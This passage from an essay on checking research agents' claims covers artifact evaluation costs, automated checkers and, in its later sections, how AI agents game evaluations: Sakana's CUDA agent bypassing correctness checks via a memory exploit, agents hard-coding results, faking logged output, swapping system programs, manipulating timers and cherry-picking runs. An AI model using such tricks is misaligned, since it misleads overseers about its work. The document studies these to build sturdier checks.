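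A checker can learn more from failures by recording their type. A claim is *blocked* if the test never produced a result to compare, and *contradicted* if the test ran as intended and the result fell outside the tolerance. In the first example, suppose that packaging problems stop a quarter of all artifacts from running, whether the claims are true or false, and that every true claim whose test runs gives the right result. Packaging problems then block 20 of the 80 true claims and five of the 20 false ones. Of the 15 false claims whose tests run, 11 are contradicted, which together with the five blocked ones makes 16 failures among the false claims.

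| Outcome | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Contradicted | 0 | 11 | 100% |
| Matched | 60 | 4 | 6% |

The 44% figure combined two very different situations. The 25 blocked claims are no more likely to be false than they were before the attempted rerun, while all 11 contradicted claims are false. In practice, some true claims would be contradicted because of randomness or a version mix-up, so a checker should confirm the version and try another run before reaching a verdict. A contradiction that persists after those checks is good evidence against a claim, but a blocked test usually isn't. Recording which of the two happened takes almost no effort, and most of the value of premise 4 depends on the distinction.

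A blocked test may still be evidence against a claim, because someone who invented a result has no working experiment to package, and careless packaging may go with careless research. The small difference between sound and faulty repositories in the AutoSOTA audit suggests that the connection was weak there, but with only 28 faulty repositories the audit could have missed a stronger one. If a compulsory standard allowed blocked claims to be accepted, an agent with a false claim could also avoid being contradicted by leaving out a file. It is therefore sensible to leave a blocked claim unaccepted and send the package back for repair, without recording the claim as false.

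### Testing the package first

Agents can avoid many of these failures more easily than people can. Human authors have little time to prepare an artifact after their paper is accepted, and they get little credit for doing it. A research agent can start an empty container, copy in only the files it plans to submit, follow its own written instructions, and compare the output with the claim. If something breaks, it can fix the package and start over in a new container. Olszewski and colleagues recommend a similar test for people, checking that a non-expert can run the artifact from the instructions alone.

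This would catch missing files, unrecorded dependencies, file paths that exist only on the author's machine, and programs that finish without reporting a result. Developers can also have all their agents package work the same way. Among the ISI artifacts, 38% used more than one packaging method, and Mirkovic and colleagues argue for common standards.

The test has to use the package exactly as the checker will receive it. AutoSOTA works in containers, yet many of its released repositories lacked a dataset or a model file. A successful run in the agent's own workspace does not show that the released files are complete. D'Elia and colleagues saw human authors accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying up an artifact that had already passed. For an agent, the simplest safeguard is to run the clean test last and repeat it if anything in the package changes afterwards.

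A package that passes a clean test may still need rare hardware or private data, and it may stop working later. Saving the complete software environment helps it work for longer, though Collberg and Proebsting warn that a saved virtual machine can distort speed measurements and may contain old software with known security holes. Ballon reports that Mirkovic and Balenson have proposed "living artifacts", in which other researchers keep updating the code while the published version is preserved. The updates would help people build on the work, but the preserved version matters more for checking the original claim, because an update might change the result.

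When an agent has to submit the record of its clean test, later failures are easier to interpret. If the package stops working a year later, the cause is probably something that changed in the meantime. If it runs on the day of submission but gives a different number, the checker can compare the two runs for differences in hardware, seed or data before concluding that the claim is wrong. If a file the program needs was never in the package, the agent cannot have run the test it reported. The research claim might still be true, but the agent's account of its checking was false, which is a good reason to examine the rest of its report more closely.

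## What checking costs, and who can do it

Premise 5 is that checking is practical with the resources available. Artifact evaluation at conferences mostly uses volunteers' time, and few conferences have accounted for that time as closely as SC21, the 2021 edition of a large supercomputing conference. *Expanding the Scope of Artifact Evaluation at HPC Conferences* (Malik, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2022) describes SC21's evaluation.

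SC21 recruited 48 graduate students, postdocs and other early-career researchers to review artifacts. Each first read seven or eight of the artifact descriptions required with every submission. After the conference accepted 99 papers, the committee received applications for at least one badge for 69 of them and had three to four weeks to evaluate their artifacts. The table leaves out two papers that later dropped out of the programme, and uses the common names for the badges.

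| Badge | Papers that applied | Papers that received it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 66 | 66 | 100% |
| Functional | 57 | 52 | 91% |
| Reproduced | 50 | 38 | 76% |

The committee did not require identical numbers for the Reproduced badge. If evaluators could not get the authors' hardware, they and the authors agreed what to look for on the available machines, such as whether one algorithm was still significantly faster than another. This took a lot of discussion. Evaluators and authors exchanged 879 comments through the review system, up to 50 on a single paper, and more by email and Slack.

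Fourteen evaluators answered a survey afterwards. They spent between zero and 30 hours on each artifact, with a weighted average of 13, or 40 to 50 hours per person in total. Half ran into failures during the evaluation, and 57% did not find adequate hardware. When asked how many artifacts they would like to evaluate in future, 71% said two and the rest said no more than three.

Malik and colleagues call the time required reasonable, and the chairs had planned for more, at 20 hours per artifact. The committee had 133 assignments, which put just under two evaluators on each paper. At 13 hours per assignment, that is about 1,700 hours of skilled work, or 25 hours for each paper that took part. The estimate is rough because fewer than a third of the committee answered the survey.

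### Why the estimates differ

The computer systems conference ASPLOS gives a much lower figure in *For Reviewers*, a page for prospective members of its artifact committee. It expects an evaluator to review two or three artifacts in 10 to 15 hours, or about five hours each. Evaluators told the early committees that each artifact took one to two days, which is closer to SC21's average.

ASPLOS's figure is a forecast for potential volunteers, while the other two come from people who had done the work. The work also differs. ASPLOS encourages evaluators to bid for artifacts in their own area. At SC21, some experiments needed a supercomputer, and access was approved for individual chairs, so the organisers have to apply again whenever the chairs change.

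The effort needed to check an artifact probably depends most on how deep the check goes. According to Communications of the ACM, the early committees asked evaluators to find an artifact's limits by altering the supplied inputs or inventing new ones, which amounts to a small new run. Timperley, Herckis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 researchers, including 32 who had served on artifact committees, in *Understanding and improving artifact sharing in software engineering research*. One of the 32 said that some members "uncritically run the scripts provided by the authors", while others spend several days reading the code and occasionally find severe problems.

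*Evaluating the artifacts of SIGCOMM papers* (Saucez, Iannone and Bonaventure, 2019) describes two committees for computer networking papers that judged whether artifacts were available, functional and reusable, but did not validate results because they lacked the resources. By contrast, the economists and political scientists who reanalysed published articles spent 13 working days on each.

A figure for evaluation hours therefore means little without a description of the check. Five hours may be too few to find leaked test data or a misdescribed method.

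### Finding people who can judge the work

The early organisers chose senior PhD students and postdocs as evaluators because they know current software tools and reply promptly. But someone who can install the software may not be able to judge whether an experiment supports a claim. Of 26 authors who answered Saucez and colleagues' survey, only 60% agreed that their evaluators were competent, and the organisers sometimes had to send many emails to find a candidate. Treude and colleagues argue that even a well-documented artifact in a container can take substantial domain expertise to assess.

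Many systems researchers doubt that checking artifacts is worth the effort. *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023) describes a workshop discussion in which most attendees wondered whether conferences should drop the Reproduced badge. They thought that first- and second-year students could tell whether an artifact was available and working, but might lack the expertise to test its results thoroughly. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) reports that most artifacts at software engineering conferences receive the badges their authors request, and questions whether so many evaluators are making the best use of their time.

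The workshop's attendees also argued that computer science had too little evidence of fraud to justify checking every paper, and that evaluators should not act as police. This argument is reasonable for human authors but much weaker for research agents, because audits have repeatedly found invented results and methods in the agents' reports.

### Packaging and computing

Preparing an artifact also takes authors time, and some of the researchers whom Timperley and colleagues surveyed thought that time would be better spent on the paper itself or the next one. Others feared that someone would find a mistake in their analysis or beat them to a follow-up paper. The survey was designed to collect the range of reasons, so it doesn't show how common each one is, but authors' behaviour suggests that the reluctance is widespread. At the software engineering conference FSE, 196 of the papers accepted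 from 2015 to 2018 had artifacts, but authors submitted only 74 of those artifacts for evaluation.

Some of this work is slow because a typo that would be harmless in a paper can make an artifact impossible to run without a lot of debugging, as Keahey, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science*. Authors who use a cluster that someone else configured may not know which of its settings affect their results. Participants in the HotOS discussion said students might spend months preparing an artifact.

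A research agent avoids most of these burdens. It can record every command as it works, and testing its own package takes only some machine time. It also has no next paper to protect. Good packaging saves evaluators time too. At SC21, evaluators and authors mainly discussed build problems, poor documentation and uncertainty about which results to reproduce.

Computing costs do not fall in the same way, because a full rerun repeats the experiment no matter who designed it. The checker can at least skip the search that led to the result. AutoSOTA considered only papers whose main experiment took at most four GPU-hours. If its improved versions run as quickly as the originals, rerunning 1,000 of them would take at most 4,000 GPU-hours and cost at most $12,000, assuming a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

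Other experiments cost far more. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026), a researcher describes spending about $20,000 on a technical comparison that reviewers required before they would accept a paper. A thousand checks at that price would cost about $20 million.

Many experiments are also expensive or slow to rerun. To test Artisan, their agent for regenerating published tables, Baek and Pradel found 72 recent software engineering papers with badges and artifacts that used Docker, a popular container system. They excluded 40 of these papers, even though all the artifacts were well packaged and people had already evaluated them. Nine relied on services such as paid language models, 19 needed GPUs or other special hardware, and 12 reported running times over eight hours.

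### A budget for 1,000 reports

If *N* is the number of reports, *r* the number of evaluators per report and *h* the hours per evaluation, the human time needed is

$$H = N \times r \times h.$$

If two evaluators each spent SC21's average of 13 hours on every report, checking 1,000 agent reports would take 26,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 13 years.

| Basis for the estimate | Hours per evaluation | Total hours | Working years |
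|---|---|---|---|
| ASPLOS's forecast | 5 | 10,000 | 5 |
| SC21's survey | 13 | 26,000 | 13 |
| Early committees, at two eight-hour days | 16 | 32,000 | 16 |
| SC21 chairs' plan | 20 | 40,000 | 20 |

A large company might be able to afford the salaries, but finding the people would be harder. If each evaluator took two artifacts, as most of the SC21 respondents preferred, 1,000 reports would need 1,000 qualified evaluators. In 2025, EuroSys needed 98 committee members for 45 papers.

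Checking the output of a single research agent could also require a large team. FARS wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, or about two and a half weeks. At 26 hours per paper, checking them all would take 4,316 hours, so keeping pace would require about 43 people working full time. Even if better packaging halved the time per evaluation, it would still take more than 20 people.

### Automated checkers

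Keahey and colleagues' workshop report recommended using AI for the most tedious parts of the job, such as setting up the software environment. Several teams have since built tools for this and other parts of the job. Artisan tries to regenerate a paper's numbers. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ArtifactCopilot, which examines a whole artifact and recommends a badge. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that predicts whether security artifacts will run and tries to set them up. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (Amougou Mbida and Angermeir, 2026) presents a program that reads a package's files and compares them with a checklist.

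| Tool | Test set | Main result | Language models and their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan | 60 tables from 23 papers | Regenerated 44 tables | GPT-5.1, $0.45 per table |
| ArtifactCopilot | 60 artifacts | Chose the same badge as people 71% of the time | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, $0.125 per artifact |
| Security toolkit | 126 papers | Right about whether the code ran for 72% | GPT-4o-mini and a small model run locally |
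| Package checker | 5 packages | Agreed with people on 75% of criteria | Mostly GPT-5 mini and nano |

These prices are much lower than the cost of a person's time. The papers in Artisan's test averaged 2.6 usable tables, so checking 1,000 similar papers would cost about $1,200 in model fees, plus the cost of computing for the experiments. Artisan took an average of 48 minutes per table, including the time to run the code. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, so a new version could probably be more accurate.

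#### Regenerating the numbers

Artisan receives the paper, its artifact and a copy of the table with the digits of the results replaced by question marks. Baek and Pradel hid the digits because, when they supplied the real table, the agent in one run stored an encoded copy of it in its script and decoded it when the script ran. The encoding kept the answers from being visible in the code.

The agent explores the artifact, runs experiments and submits a script. A program runs the script in a new container and compares its output with the real table. If some values are wrong, the program shows the agent which ones are right and keeps the rest hidden. Once all the values match, a language model reads the script and rejects it if it only copies stored results.

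Artisan did much better than the simpler agent it was built on, which regenerated only 14 of the 60 tables with the same model. Of Artisan's 44 successful scripts, 24 repeated the experiment as fully as the artifact allowed, and the other 20 recalculated the table from raw data stored in the artifact. Recalculating is reasonable when an experiment takes hundreds of hours and its author is trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence for a research agent's claims because the agent could have invented the raw data.

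A person had already regenerated every table in Artisan's test, so Artisan was at fault in all 16 failures, and a failure on a new paper would be weak evidence against that paper's claim. Baek and Pradel had also corrected any tables they knew to be wrong, so the test cannot show how often Artisan would find some way to produce a false number.

That could happen, because an agent that learns which values match can keep changing the analysis until the others match too. For one table, Artisan's first script gave the wrong p-values because the artifact had recorded them before the statistical correction described in the paper. Artisan added the correction and then matched the table. The change was right in this case, but a checker should report any such change so that a reader can judge it.

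#### Judging the whole artifact

ArtifactCopilot keeps a record of this kind. It follows ArtifactGuide, a set of scoring rules that Wu and colleagues based on ACM policy, interviews with 20 people experienced with artifacts, and trial reviews. The rules grade everything the checker does to make an artifact work, from installing a missing package to changing the algorithm, the metric or the processing of important data. An artifact that needs one of the last three changes cannot earn the Functional badge. Results stored in the artifact don't count as evidence until the checker has run something.

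Writing precise criteria takes little effort and makes any checker more reliable. The badges are so vague that two of the researchers, separately reviewing 24 artifacts with a draft of the rules, chose the same badge only 54% of the time. They disagreed, for example, about whether a functional artifact had to reproduce everything or only a representative part. After they settled such points, their agreement on the 60 test artifacts was strong. Clearer rules also helped three general coding agents, which agreed with people 11 to 28 percentage points more often when they had ArtifactGuide and step-by-step instructions instead of the ACM's definitions.

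ArtifactCopilot errs mostly by being too strict. People judged 34 of the 60 test artifacts to be at least functional, and ArtifactCopilot recognised an average of 24 of them. It almost never passed an artifact that people had failed, making about one such error across three complete runs of the test. A pass is therefore much more informative than a fail. However, ArtifactCopilot gave the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. The Functional badge also does not certify that an artifact's output matches the paper's numbers.

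#### Scores that look better than they are

The security toolkit's 72% accuracy is slightly lower than a program would have scored by always predicting failure, since about 74% of the artifacts in the test did not run. The toolkit's first stage reads the text and is supposed to drop hopeless cases early, but it passed about 95% of papers. A later stage, an agent that sets up the code, got only 28% of the runnable artifacts working. During development, this agent proposed commenting out an entire program, which would have let it run without doing anything.

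Amougou Mbida and Angermeir's package checker instead reports too many failures. They distilled 380 requirements from 34 sources into 51 criteria and automated 31 of them. When the checker reported that a package failed a criterion, it was right only 57% of the time. It sometimes failed packages for lacking trained models when the studies had only rerun other people's code. The test covered just five packages, so the exact rate is uncertain.

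A checker like this is more useful to authors than to a committee, because an agent that runs it before submitting can dismiss a mistaken complaint with little effort, while a committee that acted on the same complaint would reject good work.

#### What people would still have to do

Because automated fail verdicts are unreliable, people would have to check many of them. Suppose a committee let ArtifactCopilot award passes and gave every other artifact a full human review. At the rates in Wu and colleagues' test, people would have to review about 600 of 1,000 reports, which would take 15,600 hours, or almost eight working years. ReAgent flagged 39 of the 96 AutoSOTA repositories. At that rate, people would review about 406 reports, which would take 10,600 hours.

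The time falls much further if each flag identifies a specific problem. An evaluator who only has to check whether line 40 of a program loads the test labels does not need 13 hours. Assuming one person could settle each of the 406 flagged reports in two hours, the total would be 812 hours, or about five months of work. An automated checker that identifies the exact problem could therefore save more human time than a slightly more accurate one that gives only a verdict.

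### When one AI vouches for another

If a language model writes the report and another language model approves it, a mistake that both tend to make could pass unnoticed. Readers would then have to trust the second model's judgment, even though the standard is meant to replace trust in an agent's prose. Wu and colleagues recommend using such tools to gather evidence for human reviewers rather than to issue badges on their own.

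The best reply is to make the checker produce evidence too. Artisan's scripts run without Artisan, so a reader who distrusts it can read a script and rerun it, which takes much less time than working out how to reproduce the table from scratch. Baek and Pradel's handwritten scripts for the same tables had a median length of 57 lines.

Someone has to read at least some of the scripts. When Baek and Pradel tested the language model that looks for copying, it missed three of 30 scripts with copied results. It also rejected one legitimate script because it failed to identify a results file as newly generated. A checker could avoid some of this judgment by removing stored result files, notebook outputs and the paper's PDF before running a script. The agent had taken the numbers from these sources in 26 of the 30 copying scripts.

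People can also check a random sample of reports. Suppose an automated checker has accepted 1,000 reports, 50 of which are unsound, and that human evaluators can recognise an unsound report. Reviewing 100 of the 1,000 would take 2,600 hours. The chance of missing all 50 unsound reports would be under 1%, but the evaluators would find only about five of them. Sampling can show how far to trust the checker, but most of the unsound reports would remain accepted unless the results led to a wider review.

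The people in the sample need to reach their own verdict before they see the checker's. Wu and colleagues had eight researchers review artifacts with and without ArtifactCopilot's reports. Those who had a report were more confident, and their decisions agreed with it in 15 of 16 reviews. That agreement could mean the reports were right, or that the reviewers deferred to them.

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of unsound reports. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same reports, as many as 20% could. Two models trained on similar text may well miss many of the same reports. Combining a rerun with a static check is probably safer, because they catch different faults.

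Human reviewers can miss inconsistencies too. The 13 papers in which Baek and Pradel found them had all passed an evaluation by people. A fair test would compare an automated checker with the review that would otherwise take place, and most of 1,000 agent reports would probably get none.

Premise 5 is therefore plausible for experiments that run within a few hours on ordinary hardware, if programs do most of the checking and people handle the doubtful cases and a random sample. It fails if every report needs two human evaluators. When experiments are long or need scarce hardware, a full check can cost nearly as much as the final experiment, and cheaper language models will do little to lower that cost.

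## How the standard can be gamed

Premise 6 is that false evidence is hard to pass off as true. Conference committees have mostly dealt with cooperative authors, so the best evidence on this premise comes from reward hacking by AI systems. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. For example, a coding agent with a failing test can fix the program or delete the test, and a poorly designed scoring system gives both the same score.

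A research agent under an artifact standard can supply false output, such as numbers written into the program or copied from a stored file. It can also get a high score by exploiting a mistake in the evaluation harness, the program that runs the work and computes its score. Or it can submit accurate but unrepresentative evidence, perhaps by listing only the claims that are easy to support. An agent can do any of these without intending to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, ignores intent when it looks for cheating in its AI evaluations, because a score obtained by defeating the evaluator's purpose is misleading whether or not the model understood that purpose.

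### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

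*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that translated PyTorch operations into kernels, then wrote new versions in rounds, using the fastest correct ones as examples for the next round. A harness compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. The operations came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. The median speedup across all 250 was only 1.34 times, and gains of 50 times or more came from a few operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix.

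Sakana caught the agent reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and threw those results out. It then released more than 17,000 kernels, which its paper called "verified". A user outside the company tested a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times and found it was about three times slower than PyTorch.

By February 24, four days after the paper's date, Sakana had admitted the problem and apologised. It said the agent had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana said it had made the harness more robust and would revise the paper.

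Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how an exploit of this type can work. The harness computes the right answer with PyTorch, and the answer stays in memory. The agent's kernel then does nothing. When the harness checks the kernel's output, it reads the same block of memory, which still holds PyTorch's answer, so the kernel appears correct and extremely fast.

The problem affected more than a few spectacular kernels. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports a test of Sakana's released kernels for the 100 simplest tasks, using KernelBench's public evaluation method. The speedup was 0.82, which is slower than PyTorch, while Sakana had reported a median of 1.13. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. Sakana's original scripts were private, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and software differences may explain part of the drop.

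That September, Sakana's team (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that more than 80 of KernelBench's first 200 tasks were faulty. Their updated agent had an average speedup of 3.13 on all 200 tasks, but only 1.49 without the faulty ones. One of the faulty tasks was multiplication by a diagonal matrix. KernelBench's PyTorch version is needlessly slow, so a kernel that does the calculation in the obvious way is 51 times faster. A programmer could get most of that speedup by rewriting the PyTorch code.

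The team also built a sturdier test, robust-kbench, which runs each kernel from several starting states and on several kinds of input, and times it in more than one way. On this test, the agent's best speedups on single operations were around 2.5 times.

In this case, runnable code accompanied a false claim that the company apparently believed. An evaluator who reran Sakana's kernels in Sakana's own harness would probably have got the same numbers and awarded a badge. But releasing the code also let outsiders expose the false claim within days, because they could run the kernels under their own test. If Sakana had released only the paper, readers might have doubted the figures but could not have measured the kernels themselves.

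The second lesson is weaker than it looks. Strangers checked these kernels because the claims were spectacular and potentially worth a lot of money. Few people would volunteer to check an agent's report of a 4% gain on an obscure benchmark, especially if it were one of hundreds that week.

### How often agents exploit a test

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at a computer's command line and a script checks whether it has succeeded. The researchers told three leading models to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and did not show them the scripts. The models made 4,848 passing attempts. A language model classified 75% of these as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. In total, 323 tasks (16%) had at least one successful exploit. The researchers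 checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

Because the models had instructions to cheat, the 16% figure shows how many tests they could exploit, not how often they would. Studies of how often models cheat have found very different rates. NIST searched the logs of its evaluations and found successful cheating in 0.3% of those for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. Both figures are lower bounds. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, hacked the reward in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks, so it is closer to a research agent's work.

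*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, studied agents that improve code over many steps. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests but not on a second, more realistic set. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the agent's score rose on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. These figures include overfitting, where an agent tunes its code to the visible tests without exploiting any mistake in them. An artifact check needs to catch both overfitting and exploits, because the claimed improvement is false either way.

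The same study found that the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after ten steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. This suggests a risk in letting authors repair an artifact until it passes, as EuroSys does. Human authors use the extra attempts to fix a missing file or a broken script, but an agent that can resubmit a hundred times and learns each time whether it passed is effectively optimising against the check. A committee could allow unlimited repairs to the packaging but limit how many times an author may see the result of the final comparison. Asking the agent to criticise its own work is less dependable. It cut the rate on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings.

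The problem persists in better models. NIST noted in late 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more on versions of common benchmarks that researchers had made impossible to solve honestly. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (August 2026) reported early runs in which an agent's kernels appeared more than 1,000 times faster than the baseline. The harness had used the same input in every round, so a kernel could save its first answer and return it in later rounds.

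### False output

The simplest way to fake a result is to edit the record of it. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison released Showboat, a tool that coding agents use to demonstrate what they have built. The agent gives Showboat a command, and Showboat runs it and writes both the command and its output into a document (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*). The person supervising the agent can then see the software working without running it.

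Willison reports that he has seen agents cheat. A Showboat document is an ordinary text file, so an agent can open it and type in any output. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it. Showboat has a command that reruns the whole document and checks whether anything has changed. This should reveal an invented output if the original command gives the same answer every time. Willison is not entirely convinced by that feature's design.

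Rerunning an agent's commands does not expose false output if the agent has altered the programs that those commands run. One task in Zhong and colleagues' audit required agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The test read the output of a standard program that lists the resolutions a display supports. Some agents replaced that program with a script that only printed the three required lines. Showboat would have recorded this output, and a rerun on the same machine would have produced it again.

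To defend against this, the checker can install the standard software on a clean machine and copy over only the submitted package. This removes any tampering outside the package, but not numbers that the author hard-coded in the submitted code, as happened in one of the AutoSOTA repositories.

Withholding the expected values from an AI checker, as Artisan does and ARA allows, stops the checker from copying them and reporting a match. It does not stop the author, who already knows the values, from writing them anywhere in the code.

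A checker can catch gaming by asking for a result that nobody has yet computed. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for kernels written by seven leading models. One task was ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all between zero and one, so the right answer was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times.

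Zhang and colleagues tested every kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed the ReLU kernel. Exploits of this type affected 11.6% of the problems. The method needs no new kernels and only a small addition to the existing harness.

But fresh inputs help only if the right answer depends on them. Zhang and colleagues had to drop three KernelBench tasks because their correct output is zero for every possible input, so a program that always outputs zero would pass every fresh run. They also used the altered inputs only to check correctness and still measured speed on the original inputs, so a kernel that gave right answers but manipulated the timer would have passed.

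### Flawed tests

An agent that exploits the harness can submit a program that runs exactly as supplied and gets a score the harness computed. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists several common patterns besides reading PyTorch's answer from memory. A model may call an existing library instead of writing the kernel the task asks for. It may write a kernel but run something simpler instead. Or it may start the work on one of the GPU's queues while the harness times another, so the timer stops before the work is finished.

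Similar patterns could appear in any field. A method presented as new might be an old one, a component might never switch on (as in one AutoSOTA repository), and a test might measure the wrong thing.

A static check is a good way to find a missing or unused method. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how researchers screened Sakana's released kernels without running them. For each of 59 tasks, they reviewed the code of the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

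But code reviewers make mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned three AI reviewers to look for different errors in kernels, and their accuracy was between 73% and 82% on small sets of correct and incorrect kernels. The errors in those kernels were mostly honest mistakes. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear whenever it patches the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It recommends that a person inspect any output with a very high score, even if it has passed every automated check.

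#### Protecting the measurement

The harness is much safer if the submitted code cannot access it. KernelBench measured time with an ordinary Python function, and a program running in the same process can replace that function with one that always returns zero. The harness then divides by zero seconds and reports an infinite speedup. Running the timer in a separate process prevents this. *CANN Bench* (2026) runs submissions in isolated processes, tests them on hidden cases and can refresh the inputs between runs.

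Another approach is to test the work in the setting where people would use it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) inserts each kernel into a complete AI framework and measures how quickly the whole system responds. A kernel that hides work on another queue either delays the response, which increases the measured time, or produces wrong answers. This test is closer to what a user cares about, but it takes more effort to build and run than a test of the kernel alone.

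A checker can also compare a claim with what is physically possible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The chip has to do about $2 \times 4096^3$ arithmetic operations and move about 96 megabytes of data, and the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{137 \times 10^{9}\ \text{operations}}{990 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}},\ \frac{96\ \text{MB}}{3.35\ \text{TB per second}}\right) \approx 0.14\ \text{ms}.$$

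If a kernel's reported time is shorter than the limit allows, the kernel has almost certainly skipped some of the work. This check takes a few minutes and requires no trust in the author, but it catches only large exaggerations. A reported time of 1.5 milliseconds for a kernel that actually takes 2 is well within the limit and would pass.

Most scientific claims have no physical ceiling, but a checker can sometimes create one, as Luo and colleagues did by secretly flipping test labels.

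### Attacking the harness before an agent does

Harness designers usually fix a flaw after someone has exploited it. Zhong and colleagues propose finding the flaws first, using three AI agents in a loop. The hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the harness to block the exploit. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

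The researchers let the hacker read the harness's code, which helped it find exploits that an outsider would probably miss. In one case the hacker noticed that the score was the reference program's time divided by the kernel's time. It found the reference program in memory and slowed it down with pointless work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by hackers without access to the code used this trick.

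In a later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the finished harnesses. It is a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash agents that built the defences. In some attacks it was given a description of a known exploit, and in others it had to find its own.

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal Bench before | Terminal Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
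| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The 98% for KernelBench in the table is the rate after an AI agent relaxed two of the defences. Before that, the loop's final harness stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save money, the team had used a fixed reference solution for KernelBench instead of an AI solver. That solution never used the usual PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked the function.

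On Terminal Bench, the hardened tests still let through 39% of attacks with known exploits, and they rejected more honest work than before. For example, one task asked agents to repair a faulty statistical program. The fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which stopped agents from faking success but also failed solvers who had fixed the program in another reasonable way. Some tests have flaws that no code change can fix. One task asked agents to delete a file securely by overwriting its data several times. Inside the container, secure deletion leaves the same traces as ordinary deletion, so the harness cannot verify which method the agent used.

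The two benchmarks also differ in how much their tasks have in common. Every KernelBench task in the experiment used the same harness, so a fix for one task protected them all. All the final defences on the task the researchers examined came from work on 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests. A research agent's claims are often more like Terminal Bench tasks, because an agent that studies a new question may write a new harness that nobody has attacked before.

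Zhong and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from cheating by a developer who runs the evaluation, and say that such a developer "can bypass any code-level defense". A research agent that writes both the experiment and its test harness is in that developer's position. Hardening is therefore most useful when the harness belongs to someone else, such as the official evaluator of an established benchmark. If a claim needs a new harness, the checker could write a second one from the report's description, or at least attack the author's version before relying on it, but either would take far longer than a rerun.

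### Evidence that is accurate but unrepresentative

An author can mislead a checker with genuine evidence. For instance, a claimed improvement depends on the baseline as much as on the new method, and the baseline may be unusually weak. KernelBench originally compared kernels with PyTorch in a slow mode that leaves part of a modern GPU idle. Users can turn on the faster mode with one line of code and lose very little accuracy.

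Zhang and colleagues turned it on and applied their hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels went from faster than PyTorch to slower on average. At the middle difficulty level, the faster baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The kernels had not changed, and their original timings were accurate. The benchmark's designers had picked the baseline here, but a research agent often picks its own, and a rerun would repeat the same weak comparison.

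Keeping a favourable run is just as easy. Suppose a method has no real benefit, but random variation gives each run a 5% chance of looking like a clear improvement. An agent that makes 20 independent runs has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of getting at least one good result. If it submits that run with its seed, the checker will reproduce the number exactly. AI Scientist v2 did something similar when it chose among finished experiments by their test scores.

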